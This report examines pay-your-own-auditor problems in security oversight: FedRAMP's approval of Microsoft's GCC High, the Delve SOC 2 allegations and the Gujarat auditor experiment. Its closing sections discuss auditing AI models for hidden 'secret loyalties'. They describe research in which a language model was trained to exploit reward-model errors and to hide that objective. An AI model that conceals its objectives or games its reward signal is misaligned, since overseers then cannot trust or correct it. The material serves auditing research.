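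Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail, and that FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the programme, said the company may have been incompetent at drawing the diagrams "because there was no standard to draw them to". A spokesperson said that Microsoft found other ways to share the information. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's engineers struggled to map its products, and others blamed the decades-old code underneath. If that is right, the company may have been unable to draw the diagrams rather than unwilling to share them, though this would probably not have reassured the reviewers.

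In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials. After a call with the White House, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, believed it would support him if he stood firm with Microsoft. In October he told the company that FedRAMP was ending its review of GCC High and that Microsoft would have to start over if it wanted authorisation. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but they still did not have the diagrams. One reviewer told Justice officials that each time the team managed to see inside part of the product, it found a problem.

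### What the assessors said in private

Microsoft's own assessors, Coalfire and later its replacement, Kratos, also had doubts, according to a former reviewer. The reviewer said that in 2020 both firms told FedRAMP it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft for a sufficient assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report such concerns in confidence because it recognised that a firm paid by the company it assesses might keep criticism out of its official report. Researchers have measured the effects of this auditee-pays model in other industries.

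Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that its own talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings and saw no need for any. The only source for what Kratos and Coalfire said privately is therefore one unnamed reviewer, although other people who had worked with FedRAMP also described the private channel.

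GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about the channel. It said that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. It also said that an assessor who runs into problems should report them as a formal finding so that the seller can fix them. Anyone reading an official report would assume that the assessor had done so. If Kratos recommended GCC High in its report but told FedRAMP privately that it could not get a full picture, the report understated Kratos's doubts. An agency that saw only the report could not allow for those doubts, as FedRAMP could.

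Private warnings also leave a weaker record. If something later goes wrong, investigators will find a formal recommendation in the file, but the warning may survive only in people's memories. FedRAMP did put some pressure on Kratos to push Microsoft harder, and placed the firm on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

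### From refusal to approval

Starting over would have signalled to the market that something was wrong with GCC High. Bergin sought help from government officials, and one Justice official told ProPublica that he urged the department to "throw around our weight". In December 2023 the parties met at GSA's headquarters. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and opposite Conrad. Bergin said that FedRAMP should essentially accept the department's and the assessor's findings. According to two people present, Rogers supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work.

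Bergin does not dispute this account. He told ProPublica that FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors, so if it distrusted Kratos's answers, it should have raised that with Kratos. He has a point, since an assessment that FedRAMP won't rely on adds cost but little assurance. But his remedy would have removed FedRAMP's own check, and FedRAMP was the only reviewer that had neither taken Microsoft's money nor already adopted the product.

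Rogers had a personal stake in the outcome because she had approved GCC High. Without FedRAMP's authorisation, she would have been the official to blame after a serious hack. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and decisions about GCC High, and that she stands by her department's rigorous evaluation.

Pressure also came from the defence sector. The Pentagon required cloud products used by its contractors to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft had sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as a product that met those standards. As the review dragged on, some contractors feared that they were breaking the rules and could lose their contracts. Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate.

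Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's permanent director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review within about a month. His new team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It worked through only two of the many services in GCC High, Exchange Online and the meeting and chat service Teams. It found fundamental problems in those two, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said they sounded like grounds for rejection.

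The same document argued for approval because a refusal would affect agencies that already used the product. The team judged an authorisation with continued oversight to be a "better value". GCC High received its authorisation on 26 December 2024. In an attached cover report, FedRAMP listed deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and told agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft.

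*Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), a reply on Microsoft's website by one of its vice presidents, describes a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. That description is hard to reconcile with a final FedRAMP review that covered two services, even allowing for the earlier work by the assessors and the Justice Department. Lorimer is more convincing when he says that FedRAMP authorisations normally come with a list of problems still to fix. GCC High was unusual because the reviewers doubted whether they could assess the system at all.

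### Why refusal became too costly

In April 2020, a refusal would mainly have affected Microsoft and one department that had only just adopted the product. By late 2024, several agencies and many defence contractors depended on it, and a refusal would have forced them to move their email and files elsewhere or keep using a product that FedRAMP had rejected. There were few alternatives. MeriTalk's *The FedRAMP High Supply Crisis Is a Federal Security Problem*, a trade-press commentary, counts only 48 fully authorised services at the High level in early 2025. That figure covers cloud services of every kind, so the choice of office software was narrower.

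The gaps in the evidence also made refusal harder to justify. Reviewers who find a specific security flaw can explain what might go wrong and how badly. For most of GCC High, the reviewers could say only that they did not know the risks, and one admitted that they could not "even quantify the unknowns". Officials could easily picture the cost of moving whole agencies to another product, and they would have to pay it immediately. Any harm from approving GCC High might never happen, and if it did, it would probably fall on somebody else.

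Agencies may use a product during its review, which favours a seller that is slow to produce evidence. The seller can keep adding customers, and each one makes refusal less likely. ProPublica does not show that Microsoft delayed for this reason. Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales, which suggests the company wanted a quick approval. But the rules gave FedRAMP little leverage over a slow seller, whatever its motives.

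The second team's choice is defensible. As Lorimer points out, officials at each agency make the final decision to accept a risk, so some agencies might have kept GCC High even after a refusal, leaving FedRAMP with no conditions to enforce. But once Microsoft had the authorisation, it had much less reason to produce the missing diagrams. FedRAMP might have done better to set a firm deadline in 2020, or later to close the product to new agencies while letting existing users stay. ProPublica does not report that anyone considered either option.

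### What the review did achieve

The review produced much more than a signed form would have. Conrad's email, the meeting minutes and the second team's summary record what FedRAMP asked for and what it did not get. The cover report gave agencies a warning that was missing from both the assessor's recommendation and the Justice Department's approval. The authorisation also required Microsoft to work through a list of remaining problems under FedRAMP's oversight, and Microsoft says it has met the conditions.

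These documents let reporters reconstruct how GCC High was approved, and they would help anyone investigating whether a false statement had influenced the approval. The Justice Department can bring cases over such statements. It has charged a former Accenture employee with misleading agencies about another cloud platform, and she denies the charges. There is no public sign of a case over GCC High. If the department opened one, it would be investigating a product that its own officials had approved and argued for.

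One episode shows the value and limits of such records. In 2025, Justice officials learned that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service the department's cloud systems, despite the department's rule about US citizens. Microsoft admits that the written security plan it gave the department for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice in government systems. Because the plan is in writing, investigators can compare it with what Microsoft did. But the assessor, the department and FedRAMP had all reviewed the product, and according to a Justice employee, officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting.

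A warning on a cover report helps only if agencies act on it. For its 2026 report, GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. The agencies did not always read the routine security reports their suppliers sent, and checking GCC High's encryption would take far more expertise than reading those reports. GAO did not name the systems and cautions that its sample cannot represent the whole government.

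### FedRAMP in late 2026

FedRAMP has far fewer people than when it approved GCC High. It had more than 80 staff at the end of 2024, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026), and 28 by September 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New ‘FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service’ for 2026* (2026). In March 2026, ProPublica reported that it had roughly two dozen staff and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. People who had worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme was now little more than a rubber stamp.

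Waterman replies that fewer than 20 of the 80 people worked on assessments, and that he moved almost all the others to that work. He says the average review time fell from a year to under 30 days. FedRAMP counts 144 authorisations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, compared with little more than 350 in its first 13 years. These figures show that the programme is faster, but they don't measure how thorough its reviews are. Conrad's team spent 480 hours reviewing GCC High and got no further than its email service.

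Waterman also wants to hire 15 security engineers for two-year terms. In July 2026 he complained publicly that hiring rules would initially limit the search to applicants with veterans' preference, and wrote that FedRAMP's future was "pretty dark" without experts from private industry (MeriTalk, *FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service Accepts First Employee Amid Hiring Challenges*). GSA put him on leave around the start of August, after these comments, and reinstated him later that month (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*).

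The government has also changed its description of what FedRAMP is for. The White House's 2024 memorandum called for an expert programme that could "analyze and validate" cloud companies' security claims. In 2026, GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves. By that standard, the GCC High authorisation looks less like a failure, since FedRAMP told agencies in the cover report what it did not know. But this role leaves the hardest judgement to agencies that often lack the staff to make it. Waterman has since said that he intends FedRAMP to take over both initial and ongoing certification from agencies, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Director Details New Cybersecurity Service, 20x Expansion*.

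He plans to do this through FedRAMP 20x, a redesigned process that GSA announced in March 2025. Sellers no longer need an agency to sponsor them. They report on a set of "key security indicators", which measure results, and continuously supply much of the data in a form that computers can check. Automated checks would make a three-year dispute over a drawing less likely. Without the sponsorship requirement, FedRAMP can also review a product before any agency depends on it, though that order isn't guaranteed. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs said that companies did not need an existing certification to win its cloud contracts (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

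FedRAMP now calls its authorisations "certifications" and has replaced the old levels with four classes. The table shows where 20x stood in early November 2026, based on *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

| Class | Closest old level | Certifications under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | Seven |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government |
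| C | Moderate | One under the full rules, for the AI company Perplexity; 14 or so from the pilot, including OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| D | High | None |

GCC High's level is therefore the only one the new process has not reached. FedRAMP (2026) published draft requirements for a Class D pilot in October. Meanwhile, GCC High continues to grow. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October* that Microsoft planned to add its data-analysis product Fabric in October.

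FedRAMP does enforce some rules strictly. Every certified service must keep an email inbox where FedRAMP can reach its security staff, and in July 2026 the programme sent all of them a test message. FedRAMP (2026) reports that 652 services responded and 10 did not, and that it began steps to revoke the certification of those 10. The requirement is clear, a failure is obvious and FedRAMP has stated the consequences. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that Waterman wants similar firmness on security flaws, with companies that cannot fix dangerous ones quickly barred from selling to the government. His own team found slow fixes, among other problems, in GCC High before it was approved, but it is much easier to revoke the certification of a product that few agencies use.

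Since August 2025, FedRAMP has prioritized chatbots and similar AI services meant for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service must have standard business features such as role-based access, keep customer data separate, and be available through GSA's purchasing schedule (FedRAMP, 2025). It must also be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months and have either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. ChatGPT joined the priority list in September 2025, and Anthropic had begun the certification process by November 2026.

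None of the five conditions concerns how the model behaves. FedRAMP examines whether a service protects the government's data, so a certificate for the transport ministry's drafting assistant could show that outsiders cannot read the briefings, but not whether it favours one railway operator. If someone discovered the engineer's loyalty after certification, the government could face the same difficulty as with GCC High, because the priority scheme selects services that many agencies already want. FedRAMP said in November 2026 that products certified in the 20x pilot were already in wide use across government.

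## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: Delve and the Gujarat experiment

Microsoft chose and paid the firms that assessed GCC High. Companies usually choose and pay the auditors of their accounts too, and most private security audits work the same way. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, because a client who dislikes a bad report can hire someone else next year. The auditor also has reasons to be honest, since a false report can lead to a lawsuit, a damaged reputation or the loss of its licence.

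Scandals rarely show the net effect of these pressures because the people involved dispute the facts, as they do in the 2026 controversy over Delve, a start-up that sold fast compliance reports, many of them to AI companies. Much better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who hired and paid the auditors at randomly chosen factories and measured the effects.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

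A company that sells software to large American customers usually has to show them a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. In the report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's controls over the systems and data it handles, using standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security. The company can also include availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

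For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. In *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, Chio (2026) describes a Type II report as confirmation that specific controls worked during a defined period, and says it was never meant to guarantee security. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he stands to gain if buyers want more than the report.

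The company's managers write a description of the system and sign an attestation that it is accurate. In the audit, the auditor lists each control with the test it ran and the result, then gives an overall opinion. The process ends in that opinion, not a certificate, though sellers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The auditor may also record exceptions that a buyer will notice only by reading the whole report.

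The arrangement depends on the auditor's independence. The auditor must design its own tests, weigh the evidence and reach its own conclusions, and it cannot audit controls that it runs for the client. Like a Cyber Essentials or FedRAMP certificate, even an honest report covers the company's controls and not whom its model favours.

### What Delve sold

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and joined Y Combinator, an investor and training programme for start-ups, in 2024. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, an article in the business magazine Inc., reports that Delve promised its AI agents would cut compliance work from months to days. The company raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. In January 2026, Kocalar told Inc. that Delve had more than 1,000 customers and had helped them win "nine-figure deals and federal contracts".

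Several of Delve's customers sold AI products and needed to reassure their own buyers. Lovable makes a tool that builds software from written instructions, Bland builds AI agents for phone calls, and 11x sells AI sales representatives.

Customers used Delve's software to adopt policies and gather evidence. Delve was not supposed to be the auditor, and a separate accounting firm signed the report. Delve says customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network.

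Such a network can make the usual conflict of interest worse. An auditor hired directly by one company risks losing that client if it reports a problem, but an auditor that gets hundreds of clients from a platform could lose them all if it becomes known for being strict. This incentive exists on any platform that refers customers to auditors, but it doesn't show that a particular auditor gave in to it.

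### The allegations and Delve's answers

In December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers were told by email that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their draft audit reports. On 18 March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of those customers, published *Delve* (2026), based on the leaked files. It alleges that the company generated the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without proper examination.

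Delve responded on 20 March and again in April. In the April response, reported in Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, the founders denied providing fake audits. They said a malicious actor had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken company data and used it for a smear campaign.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What has outside support |
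|---|---|---|
| Draft audit reports were open to the public | Human error exposed a document with links to drafts; nobody entered Delve's platform or databases | Delve's chief executive admitted the exposure |
| Auditors' conclusions stood in drafts before customers supplied their information | Claims of falsified audits are untrue, and templates are only starting points | No public finding |
| Delve supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | Customers must review, change and finalise their own materials | One customer, Wispr Flow, found gaps between its policies and its practice, but did not say that Delve had invented evidence |
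| The auditors were "certification mills" | They were independent, accredited firms that other platforms also used | No public finding |

The most quoted number is 493 of 494, the share of SOC 2 reports that Chio calls "nearly identical". DeepDelver counted how many reports contained particular sentences. One standard sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 files, as did a clumsy sentence about cloud infrastructure, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. These counts do not prove that the rest of the text matched, though DeepDelver claims separately that the reports differed only in a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and a chart of key staff.

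Shared wording also has an innocent explanation. Delve says most compliance platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on accepted standards, which produces similar reports. A hundred companies that require encrypted laptops could reasonably describe the requirement in the same words.

Identical test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver says that all 259 Type II reports it counted declared the same four controls untestable because nothing had happened to test them. In each report, the company had supposedly had no security incident, no significant change in key staff and no departing customer. The fourth control concerned cyber insurance, and the reports said it couldn't be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, but an auditor could still have checked whether the company had a policy.

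It looks suspicious that none of the 259 companies lost a customer during the audit period. If each company had only a 2 percent chance of losing any customer, and those chances were independent, the probability that none did would be 0.98 to the power of 259, or about half of 1 percent. At a more realistic 10 percent chance, it would be about one in 700 billion. If DeepDelver's count is right, someone almost certainly reported no departures without checking each company.

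That still would not prove that the final audits were false. Kaushik described the leaked files as drafts, and an auditor could receive a pre-filled draft, run its own tests and correct the results before signing. The auditors' working papers could show which evidence they opened, what they tested and what they changed between draft and signature, but those papers are not public. DeepDelver says that drafts already contained an audit firm's licence number, which would make it easy to sign them unread, but this doesn't establish that anybody did.

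Delve's claim about an attacker does not settle the matter either, because documents obtained dishonestly can still be genuine, though someone with a grudge can select them misleadingly. Sherry also reports speculation that the author was connected to a competitor. None of this explains the repeated test results, but comparing the leaked drafts with the signed reports might.

### Why customers might not complain

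DeepDelver's account of being a Delve customer is unusually frank, and partly against the writer's own interest. Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report and eventually agreed to $6,000, with a second security standard and a penetration test included. The writer's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it did not have time to rewrite them. When an automated questionnaire repeated the false claims to a prospective buyer, the writer's company kept quiet because it hoped to win the deal.

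If the account is true, the customer was a victim of poor auditing but also benefited from it for a while. This is an important weakness of the auditee-pays model. In most markets, customers who pay for careful work and get careless work have a reason to complain, but a company that commissions an audit mainly to satisfy somebody else may prefer the careless version, as long as its buyers accept the report. Those buyers need the audit to be accurate, but they did not hire the auditor and may never learn how the audit was done.

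DeepDelver writes that many large companies ticked a box without opening the report, while others asked for the penetration test and the risk assessment behind it. Those requests led the writer's company to redo its security work by hand. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary for lawyers' clients, advises buyers to ask who did the audit, what it covered and whether the findings make sense. It notes that a report of zero incidents across dozens or hundreds of organisations should invite scrutiny. However, a buyer with only one report can't see that the other 258 contain the same result.

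### What happened after the allegations

Y Combinator parted ways with Delve after the accusations, but an investor can end a relationship without proving wrongdoing. The reported dispute also involved claims that Delve had passed off another company's open-source tool as its own. Delve says the tool's licence allowed commercial use and that it had substantially rebuilt the software.

Among Delve's customers, Wispr Flow hired a rival compliance company after its internal review, Bland said it would pay an independent auditor to check its controls, and 11x said it would change provider. Lovable said it had already left in late 2025. Kaushik acknowledged that Delve "grew too fast" and had fallen short of its own standard. He offered all customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and announced a new network of auditors. A repeat audit can show whether a customer's controls work now,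 but if Delve arranges it, the customer still relies on an auditor that Delve selected.

In May 2026, Chio wrote that the allegations remained unproven, and no court or professional body appears to have made a public finding on them since. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, a blog post by a security vendor, reports that the AICPA issued a notice about allegations against a compliance vendor. The institute reportedly made no finding against anyone, but said it would act against its members if auditors had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or failed to enrol in peer review.

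Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) does not name Delve, but it describes firms that rely too heavily on compliance platforms and produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Under the AICPA's guidance, reviewers should treat an audit that was not tailored to the client's own risks as "nonconforming", meaning it broke professional standards in an important respect.

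The accounting profession checks its own members through peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. Enrolled firms need a review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 the institute warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 audit is often not enough. When they see signs of risk, such as implausibly short timetables, they may select several audits, often about five, and compare them. The comparison could reveal copied conclusions that a reviewer might never detect from a single file.

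This check is still weaker than it sounds, because a firm can issue many reports in three years and knows that a review is due. It also normally chooses and pays its reviewer, just as its own clients pay it. The AICPA says it has experts re-examine some reviewers' work and that it published draft SOC 2 criteria for 2027 in November 2026. New criteria can change what auditors are required to examine, but cannot by themselves ensure that auditors do the work.

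### The Gujarat experiment

A better way to test auditors' incentives is to change them for some companies and not others, then compare the auditors' reports with the truth. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran this experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

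Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visited the plants, measured the pollution in their chimney gases and wastewater, and reported the readings to the regulator. The regulator licensed the auditors and could remove those who lied. It could also close a badly polluting plant or have its electricity cut off. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors had little reason to expect that anyone would repeat their measurements.

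The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for two years and left the rest in the ordinary one. The two groups should therefore have been similar at the start, so later differences can reasonably be attributed to the reform. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakens the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials.

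| Feature | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat fee |
| Did anyone repeat the readings? | Auditors had little reason to expect it | Each audit had a 20 percent chance of a back-check |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

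In a back-check, a technical team visited the plant unannounced soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same places. A large gap between the readings would show that something was wrong, even if the team didn't know whether the auditor was honest or careful. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

Each report had a 20 percent chance of a back-check, so an auditor who falsified ten reports would have about an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them checked, assuming independent draws. The researchers could therefore put pressure on auditors to make every report accurate while paying to check only a fifth of them.

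### How much the auditors had been lying

The researchers also measured pollution at plants in the ordinary system, so they could check how accurate its audits were. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas. The researchers' measurements put the share at 59 percent. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, where a plant would pass without looking implausibly clean.

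Across the pollutants, 29 percent of ordinary audits falsely reported that a plant complied with the standard. Under the reform, auditors were 80 percent less likely to do so, which would bring the rate down to about 6 percent. The back-checks compare each reported reading with a separate measurement at the same plant, so they show that auditors reported more truthfully, even if part of the improvement might in theory have come from plants that cleaned up.

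Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time. They reported accurately at plants where the central pool paid them, but kept understating pollution at plants that had hired them directly. So the ordinary auditors generally knew how to measure pollution, and the false readings did not come only from a few incompetent or unusually dishonest firms. Removing the worst firms would not have fixed the problem, because the others would still have had the same reasons to lie.

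A separate survey at the end of the experiment found that plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations. This average fall was modest. If the readings followed a bell curve, it would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The fall came mainly from the heaviest polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely.

That pattern suggests that accurate audits reduced pollution through the threat of punishment. When auditors reported dirty plants to the regulator, the owners of the worst ones expected to be punished, and some decided that cleaning up was cheaper. This depended on the regulator being able to act. A truthful audit would have had less effect on an owner who knew that the regulator could not easily close the plant, much as FedRAMP could not easily refuse GCC High once agencies relied on it.

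### What the experiment could not separate

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Central payment may have mattered most, or auditors may mainly have feared the back-checks. The flat fee was also higher than plants typically paid, and was meant to cover the cost of a proper audit. Some auditors may have become more accurate because they could now afford to take the measurements. A government that copied only the central pool and kept the old low prices should not expect the same 80 percent improvement.

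The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, plants might learn to bribe the auditors assigned to them, or auditors might get to know the people who do the back-checks. The researchers supervised the programme closely, and an ordinary agency might not keep that up after the first year or two.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes a later experiment with the same regulator that gives reason to doubt that more checking always helps. The experiment roughly doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, with the extra visits chosen at random, but the plants' compliance rose only slightly. The paper argues that inspectors had already been using local knowledge to visit the plants most likely to be serious polluters, so the random visits mostly went to plants where the regulator would have found little worth punishing.

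These results are compatible. The random back-checks in the audit experiment tested the auditors, who all had something to lose from a false reading. In the inspection experiment, random visits tested the plants, and most violations were too small to bring a serious penalty. A random check deters people when a bad result has consequences for them, and adding visits doesn't ensure that.

### Evidence from other industries

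Other kinds of inspection also tend to be more lenient when the inspected firm pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when a member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the team had less training. The study did not assign payment at random, so factories that paid for their own audits might have differed in other ways, but its finding on payment is in the same direction as the Gujarat experiment's.

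Competition can make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Test stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, so stations competed by passing them. Companies that buy a security audit to close a sale also want to pass, so competition among fast, cheap auditors may lower standards instead of improving audits.

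For years, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for bond ratings, while its rival Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did during this period. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was mainly in bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

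A second opinion from someone paid by a different party can counteract this. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied what happened when Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate a company that Standard & Poor's already covered. Standard & Poor's ratings then responded more closely to the company's actual credit risk. Standard & Poor's was still paid by the companies it rated, but investors could now compare its ratings with those from Egan-Jones. Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, so the change may have other explanations.

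Company accounting provides similar evidence that checking auditors can help without changing who pays them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors who could be inspected with auditors who could not, all of them paid by the companies they audited. Those who could be inspected more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in its controls. If the result carries over to Gujarat, back-checks may account for a substantial part of the improvement there.

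*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) tested whether auditors who earned more from a financially distressed client were less willing to warn that it might collapse. It found no such link for either consulting or audit fees, and suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than losing a client. This is evidence that a market in which companies pay their own auditors can work tolerably when mistakes become public and expensive. It doesn't show that payment is harmless, because every company in the study paid its own auditor, and comparing larger with smaller fees would not reveal a bias shared by all the auditors.

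Replacing a company's auditor can also lower audit quality for a time. Italy has long required listed companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the effects in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* New auditors worked more hours, yet the quality of the companies' reported earnings was lower in the first years after a change than later. A new auditor has to learn how the client works. This was less of a problem for random assignment in Gujarat because a competent team can measure a chimney on its first visit. An auditor would need far longer to understand how a company trains a language model.

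Gujarat probably differs from these accounting studies in what happens after a false report. Investors in a collapsed company notice their losses and sue its auditor. In Gujarat, before the experiment, the people who breathed the soot could not tell which auditor had understated it. Security audits of start-ups look more like those in Gujarat, because a breach may never happen and, if one does, the buyer rarely traces it to a careless auditor. A secret loyalty is an extreme case, because it does harm without anyone knowing that the audit was wrong.

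### What a back-check of an AI audit would measure

A back-check needs something a second person can measure again, and much of an ordinary SOC 2 audit qualifies. A second auditor could pick 20 employees and check whether their laptops are encrypted, or ask the directors whether the board meeting in the minutes took place. If Delve's critics are right, a few such checks would have exposed the problem quickly. They would cost little compared with a full audit, and nobody would have to prove what an auditor intended.

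Suppose an auditor tests whether the transport ministry's drafting assistant is secretly loyal to a particular railway operator. The auditor gives it 200 pairs of briefing requests that are identical except that the operators' names are swapped, and reports that the assistant preferred the suspected operator in half of the cases, as an even-handed model would. A back-checker can repeat the same requests on the same version, possibly for less than it costs to measure a chimney's emissions. Sending them through the ministry's own account could keep the seller from knowing which requests are part of a test.

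The results won't match exactly, because language models usually vary their answers to the same request. With 200 independent cases in each test, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 10 percentage points, so it would be wrong to accuse the auditor of lying if the back-checker found a preference of 56 percent. With 2,000 cases in each test, that gap shrinks to about 3 points, and a result of 56 percent would need explaining. The back-checker would also need to confirm that the seller hadn't updated the model between the two tests.

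Such a back-check would catch an auditor who invented results or never ran the tests, but not one who honestly ran the wrong tests. If the assistant favours the operator only in briefings about track maintenance, and neither set of requests mentions maintenance, the two results will agree and both will miss the bias. In Gujarat, the auditor measured what the regulator cared about. A score on 200 requests, by contrast, is only a sample of how a model behaves, and no one knows in advance which requests would reveal a hidden loyalty.

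The back-checker could write new requests instead, which would widen the search but make disagreements harder to interpret. If only one team reports a loyalty, the other may have been careless, or the first may have been lucky or mistaken an ordinary preference for a loyalty. There is no equivalent of the second chimney reading, which settled who was wrong.

Paying auditors for accuracy runs into the same difficulty. In Gujarat, matching the back-check meant getting closer to the truth, because honest measurements of the same chimney should agree. An AI auditor paid to match a second team would have a reason to avoid unusual requests and use the standard ones the second team is likely to use. Paying the auditor for each secret loyalty it reports would encourage false alarms. A fair reward requires testing the auditor on a model for which someone else already knows the answer. For secret loyalties,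 that currently means a model in which researchers have planted one.

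## Tests of audits on models with planted objectives

Even an honest auditor who is independent of the seller might fail to find a secret loyalty. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, another group investigates the model without knowing the objective, and the first group then reveals it. Since 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, have run such games. Auditors found the objective easily in some games and failed badly in others, depending on what they could examine and how much effort had gone into hiding the objective.

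### The auditing game of 2025

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. If a reward model wrongly favours some answers, the language model can learn to exploit the error in ways that are bad for its users.

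*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reports a later audit of the same model, describes what the researchers had planted. The training texts included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. One was a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes, and another was an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Noticing the chocolate was not enough for an auditor to win. The auditor had to find the motive behind all the odd behaviour, which was to exploit known errors in reward models.

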